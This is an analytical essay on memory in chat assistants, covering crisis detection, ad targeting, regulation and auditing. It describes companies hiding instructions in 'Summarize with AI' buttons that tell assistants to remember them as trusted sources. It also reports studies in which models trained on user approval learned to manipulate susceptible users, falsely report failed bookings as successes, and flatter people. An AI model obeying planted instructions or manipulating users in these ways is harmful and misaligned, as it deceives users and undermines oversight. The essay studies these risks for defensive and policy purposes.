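Memory can also prevent harm, because the safety of an answer often depends on who asked. Suppose the pharmacist mentioned being treated for an eating disorder in the spring and now asks for a plan to lose weight quickly. Ordinary advice about eating less would suit many people but could be dangerous for the pharmacist. An assistant without memory can't take the disorder into account unless the pharmacist brings it up again, which someone who is relapsing may not want to do.

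This conflicts with protecting privacy. Claude's default of not storing health information could leave it without this warning when the pharmacist asks about dieting. Filters that reduce sycophancy can also keep out helpful memories.

Earlier conversations could also help a company recognize that someone is in danger. OpenAI compares this task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a system flags 99 percent of at-risk users and 1 percent of other users. The table shows the results for a million users, 100 of whom are at risk, if the system acted on one warning sign or waited for a second one from a separate conversation.

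| | People at risk flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning sign | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two independent warning signs | 98 | 100 | 49% |

If a company contacted someone's family on the basis of a single sign, it would be wrong 99 times out of 100. Requiring a second sign would make it right about half the time, and it would miss only one more person. A system can combine signs from different conversations only if some information carries over between them.

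The improvement would be smaller in practice because warning signs are rarely independent. A hospital pharmacist may ask about overdoses every week for work and set off the same false alarm each time. If the assistant remembered the pharmacist's job, it could avoid the false alarms, but it might also treat a question as routine when it had nothing to do with work.

OpenAI already uses some personal context for safety. It has updated its rules for ChatGPT's behaviour to make the model more sensitive to indirect signs of suicide risk. It may also use some context in temporary chats when the risk is high. The Raine complaint, if accurate, suggests that having this information does not by itself protect users.

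Turning memory off for everyone would therefore remove a possible safeguard as well as a possible cause of dependence. To test whether memory makes an assistant's response to a crisis better or worse, researchers could have clinicians judge its answers with and without the histories of people at risk who had agreed to share them. This would avoid exposing those people to the answers, but it would not show how people react to an assistant over months.

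### The record of search engines

There are no measurements for search engines comparable to those from these trials, because the main audits tracked links and clicks, not people's health or relationships. Search engines could well have contributed to individual tragedies, since they can lead someone in distress to dangerous material.

Court records are a poor way to compare chat assistants with search engines. American law generally protects companies from liability for what other people publish, which covers most of what a traditional search engine displays. A chat assistant writes its own answers, and its logs preserve both sides of the exchange. A family that blamed a search engine would therefore usually have a weaker case and less evidence, even if the harm were the same. Social media feeds have a longer legal record than search engines, and Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the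 states' claims against OpenAI resemble those that Meta settled in August 2026.

The Raine complaint alleges that Adam began to share his feelings after ChatGPT had made clear for months that it was "more friend than search engine". In Kirk and colleagues' trial, that impression depended far more on a warm personality than on memory. A better comparison of chat assistants and search engines would examine both the search histories and the chat logs of people who came to severe harm, since many of them will have used both. It would also need the same records from similar people who came to no harm, because worrying searches and conversations may be common among people who are never in danger.

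## Who could use personal data to steer users, and what limits them

The lawsuits against OpenAI concern the company's own design choices, but others may also want to influence what an assistant's users do. Advertisers have the most obvious motive, and since February 2026 they have been able to reach ChatGPT's users directly. Training can also reward manipulation that nobody intended.

### Advertisers

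OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*. Labeled ads appear below some answers for adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan. By October, when ads became available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

An advertiser on ChatGPT describes the kinds of conversation in which its product might be relevant. A custom language model then works out what the user wants from several messages, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that eligible ads compete in an auction that weighs each bid by the ad's relevance. If the user has ad personalization and memory on, OpenAI may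 also use past chats and memories to judge relevance.

Suppose two firms want to advertise below the answer to the pharmacist's question, and an ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Score without memory | Score with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training course | $3 | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 |
| Recruitment firm | $2 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 |

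The training course wins the auction unless the assistant uses memory, in which case the stored complaints about the manager double the recruitment firm's relevance and that firm wins with a lower bid. In this kind of auction, the winner pays just enough to stay ahead, which here is 0.9 / 0.6, or $1.50. The numbers are invented and OpenAI's formula may be more complicated, but memory could change which ad the pharmacist sees without changing the answer.

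Advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches to accounts. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* requires at least 25,000 matched users to target a list. The audience must still be that large after any exclusions, so an advertiser can't single out one person by excluding everyone else on the list. Google has offered similar lists for search advertising since 2015, so chat did not introduce this risk.

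The news site 404 Media tested ChatGPT's ad targeting by buying two ads and aiming them at conversations about privacy and AI (Cox, 2026, *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*). The ads carried a warning that OpenAI hires people to read users' chats. Cox thinks most users probably don't know that advertisers can target them by phone number or email address.

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers never receive chats or memories, and that no ads appear near conversations about health or politics. It does not accept political ads. Users can turn off ad personalization entirely, or turn off only the use of past chats and memory for ads. But OpenAI lists "personalized model responses" among the information it may use to personalize ads, so a memory could affect an ad by first changing the answer. It is also unclear from the company's help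 article whether a memory about health could affect an ad in an unrelated chat.

Emma Lurie and her colleagues audited the ads with 91 simulated users of different incomes and ethnicities, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of seeing an ad by 0.98. For a difference of $50,000, the odds would fall to

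0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

of their original value. If a poorer user saw ads in 3 percent of conversations, the richer one would see them in about 1.1 percent. The audit can't explain this difference, which could come from the conversations themselves or from what advertisers wanted. It did find that the ads were clearly separate from the answers.

Ad matching is still imprecise. In a marketing-software company's analysis of 50,006 commercial prompts, about one in seven ads concerned the wrong topic (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*).

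Google has been putting ads in AI Overviews on desktop since May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google still does not use content from Gmail, Drive or Photos for ads by default. But since October, its privacy policy has made an exception for people who connect that content to a Google service with personalized ads. Those services include AI Mode, according to *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). Someone who connects Gmail to get restaurant suggestions near a hotel they have booked may also get ads based on the booking. Disconnecting Gmail later does not necessarily erase what Google has already saved.

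Meta uses conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram. It announced the change in October 2025, to start that December. Someone who had chatted about hiking, for example, might see ads for boots. Meta excluded conversations about sensitive subjects such as religion, health and politics. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

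Search advertising relies mainly on the query and the user's location, though Google can add information from past activity. A search for new jobs reveals that the pharmacist may want to leave, and months of chats also reveal why. Advertisers in chat therefore have more information to use, but in the largest experiment on persuasion, short profiles added less than half a point to a model's persuasive effect.

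A company could do more harm by selling influence over the answer itself, as Salvi and colleagues' experiment with sponsored books suggests. *Just Ask for a Table* describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much, with only gentle encouragement from the operator. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports an experiment with 179 people, in which participants struggled to notice personalized ads placed within a chatbot's answers.

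None of this requires memory, although memory could make a sales pitch look more like personal advice. Users have some defence, since *Just Ask for a Table* found that a short request for a comparison table overcame the sponsored recommendations in 12 models. But users would have to suspect a sales pitch before thinking to ask.

### Firms that plant memories

Some firms have tried to influence assistants without paying for an ad. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button sends the user's assistant a prompt that requests a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. A planted memory can affect later conversations on unrelated subjects, as Help Net Security's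 *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* explains.

Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. Some could plausibly work, because Jarin's audit found that pasted text can add to an assistant's memory, and Hagar's test found that a single remembered preference can change which sources a model cites. But a model might give less weight to a company's praise of itself, and an assistant's security filters might block the instruction.

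Firms have manipulated search rankings for decades, for instance by buying links or hiding text on their pages. A successful trick raises the site's ranking for many people, so competitors can notice it and Google can demote the site. A memory planted in a chat assistant affects only the person who clicked the link that planted it, but it may last longer because often only that person can find and delete it.

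Planted memories do not fully fit the definition of targeted manipulation, because the firm sends everyone the same instruction and may know nothing about any recipient. But memory still creates this risk, because an assistant that stored nothing would lose the instruction when the chat ended.

### Training on users' approval

Manipulation can also develop without anyone planning it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models to earn approval from simulated users. The settings included therapy-style conversations, advice about harmful habits and help with bookings. Some models learned to encourage a harmful habit, or to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because this earned better ratings.

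In one test, only 2 percent of the simulated users responded well to manipulation. The models learned to recognize and manipulate these users while behaving well with everyone else. To see why training can have this result, suppose honest answers win approval from 70 percent of users, susceptible or not, while manipulative answers win approval from 90 percent of susceptible users and 10 percent of the others. A model then gets the most approval by manipulating only the susceptible users.

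| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Answers everyone honestly | 70% |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.6% |
| Manipulates only susceptible users | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 70% = 70.4% |

Training for approval favours the third model, and a company that tracked only the average would see a small improvement. The model does have to recognize susceptible users fairly reliably. If a fraction P of the people it picks out are susceptible, manipulating them earns more approval than honesty only when

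0.9P + 0.1(1 − P) > 0.7

which means that P must be above 0.75. Memory could help a model reach that accuracy, because someone's susceptibility may be clearer from months of chats than from one question.

The researchers tried adding safety examples to the training and having another model remove manipulative answers. These measures helped in some cases, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation. The study used simulated users and models that are now old, so it shows that training on approval can produce manipulation but doesn't measure how often this happens in products.

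In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered people too much. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that memory sometimes made the flattery worse, but that it had no evidence that this happened in general.

Later experiments found similar pressures. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became more successful but also made more misleading claims. Kelley and Riedl found that even models without such training accommodated users who seemed to want validation. None of this work shows that a commercial assistant has learned to single out susceptible people.

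A search engine that learns from clicks can also come to rank what people like above what helps them, but it can only choose among existing pages. A recommendation feed is a closer parallel to a chat assistant because it predicts how each user will respond to each post.

### Governments and political campaigns

The best-known cases of government influence on assistants affected all users in the same way. Chinese rules from 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and users of the Chinese assistant DeepSeek found that it avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. China imposes similar censorship on search engines.

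A pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda has published millions of articles that assistants may find when they search the web. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found such claims in only about 5 percent of answers, mostly on subjects that better sources had hardly covered. The same tactic can be used on search engines, and it requires no information about the user.

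Political targeting with personal data has mostly involved social media. Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Britain's data protection regulator later concluded that the firm's methods were mostly standard, and found that people at the company doubted the accuracy of its predictions.

Governments have done this too. In 2023 a department of the European Commission bought ads on X to promote a proposed law against child sexual abuse material, and targeted them partly by users' apparent political and religious interests. The EU's data protection supervisor ruled in 2024 that this targeting was unlawful.

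### What the law restricts

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling. The requirement applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU once the Commission has designated them. Google Search has been designated since 2023. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, but in early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate it.

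Even if an assistant is designated, it is unclear whether a rule about suggesting and ranking information would cover an answer written with the help of memory. An option without profiling would also resemble turning memory off, which ChatGPT already allows. Designation could matter more for the other duties it imposes, which include assessing risks to society, keeping a public archive of ads and giving researchers access to data.

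The act also bans online platforms from using profiling to target ads at children, or from targeting ads at anyone based on sensitive data such as their health or religion. These bans may miss promotions that nobody labels as ads. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok with simulated users, found 1,346 ads, 751 of which had no disclosure. A product placement hidden in an assistant's answer would be even harder to detect.

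The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques when they seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, change what the person decides, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

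These conditions are hard to meet. If a recruitment firm secretly had an assistant bring up the pharmacist's resentment, a regulator would still have to show that this changed the pharmacist's decision and was likely to do significant harm. Ordinary lawful advertising does not breach the ban. But the ban can apply to a system's effects as well as its maker's aims. The Commission's guidelines mention that a model may learn to manipulate people through training on human feedback.

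For now, the limits on ChatGPT's ads give EU users more practical protection. When OpenAI introduced advertising in 31 European markets in August 2026, it left out personalization and chose ads based only on the current conversation, general location and type of device, according to PPC Land. A single conversation can still reveal a great deal, but months of earlier ones should not affect the ad.

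The United States has no comparable general ban on manipulative AI, but its fair-housing and equal-credit laws restrict discriminatory ads. In 2022, Meta reached a settlement with the Justice Department under the fair-housing law. Meta agreed to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers, and to reduce differences between the people who were eligible to see a housing ad and those who saw it. These laws may not cover unpaid advice, such as Gemini's credit card suggestions.

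Enforcement may also weaken. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on unequal effects without proof of intent. Automated systems can easily produce such effects, because they may learn to treat groups differently without anyone choosing to discriminate.

American consumer law also prohibits deceptive advertising. The Federal Trade Commission told search engines in 2002 and again in 2013 to distinguish paid results clearly from ordinary ones. The same principle should apply to a paid recommendation in an assistant's answer, but regulators would first have to discover that someone had paid for it.

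Company policies can change faster than laws. In May 2024, as Deda recounts, Sam Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as a last resort. OpenAI announced ads less than two years later. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads, which removes one motive for steering users as long as the company keeps its promise.

### Why outsiders struggle to check

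Auditors use paired queries to test search engines, but these are less useful for assistants, whose answers may depend on years of private conversations and vary in wording anyway. An assistant could also steer users by leaving out a caveat, which a comparison of sources would not detect. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users cannot check whether a company has subtly adjusted its answers to favour a product.

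Simulated users help less when manipulation is selective. If 2 percent of people are susceptible, as in Williams's test, 91 simulated users who matched the population would include fewer than two susceptible ones on average. The chance of including none would be

0.98^91 ≈ 0.16

or about one in six. The simulated conversations would also have to reproduce whatever signs of susceptibility the model had learned to recognize.

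Auditors also face legal risks. They often disguise simulated accounts so that a platform will treat them as ordinary users, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) warns that anti-fraud laws can hinder this work. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that most auditors have to work without access to a platform's internal systems, partly because platforms rarely cooperate. Without that access, it is hard to build a representative sample or explain the differences an audit finds.

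Companies can already inspect conversations that outsiders can't see. Google (2026) has human reviewers read some Gemini chats after disconnecting them from users' accounts, and keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years. With similar safeguards, a company could take real questions from people who use memory, generate several answers to each with memory on and several with it off, and count how often the recommended action or product changed. Outside researchers could design the test and verify the counts without reading the chats. If 2 percent of users were susceptible, a sample of 100,000 would include about 2,000 of them, enough to study separately.

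Researchers would need different records to check for other kinds of steering. They could check for steering by advertisers by comparing which ads were selected with personalization on and off, and who paid for them. They could check for planted memories by counting how many saved memories came from outside text and seeing whether those memories changed later answers. To check for manipulation learned in training, they would need to know what the company rewarded, and whether approval rose most among users who showed signs of distress or dependence.

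The Digital Services Act lets researchers request some of this information. Since October 2025, those approved by national regulators can apply for non-public data from designated services to study risks to society. The Commission has also enforced the act's transparency rules, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for shortcomings in its archive of ads and for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The United States has no comparable law, so research on assistants there relies mainly on volunteers' data, simulated accounts and what companies choose to share.
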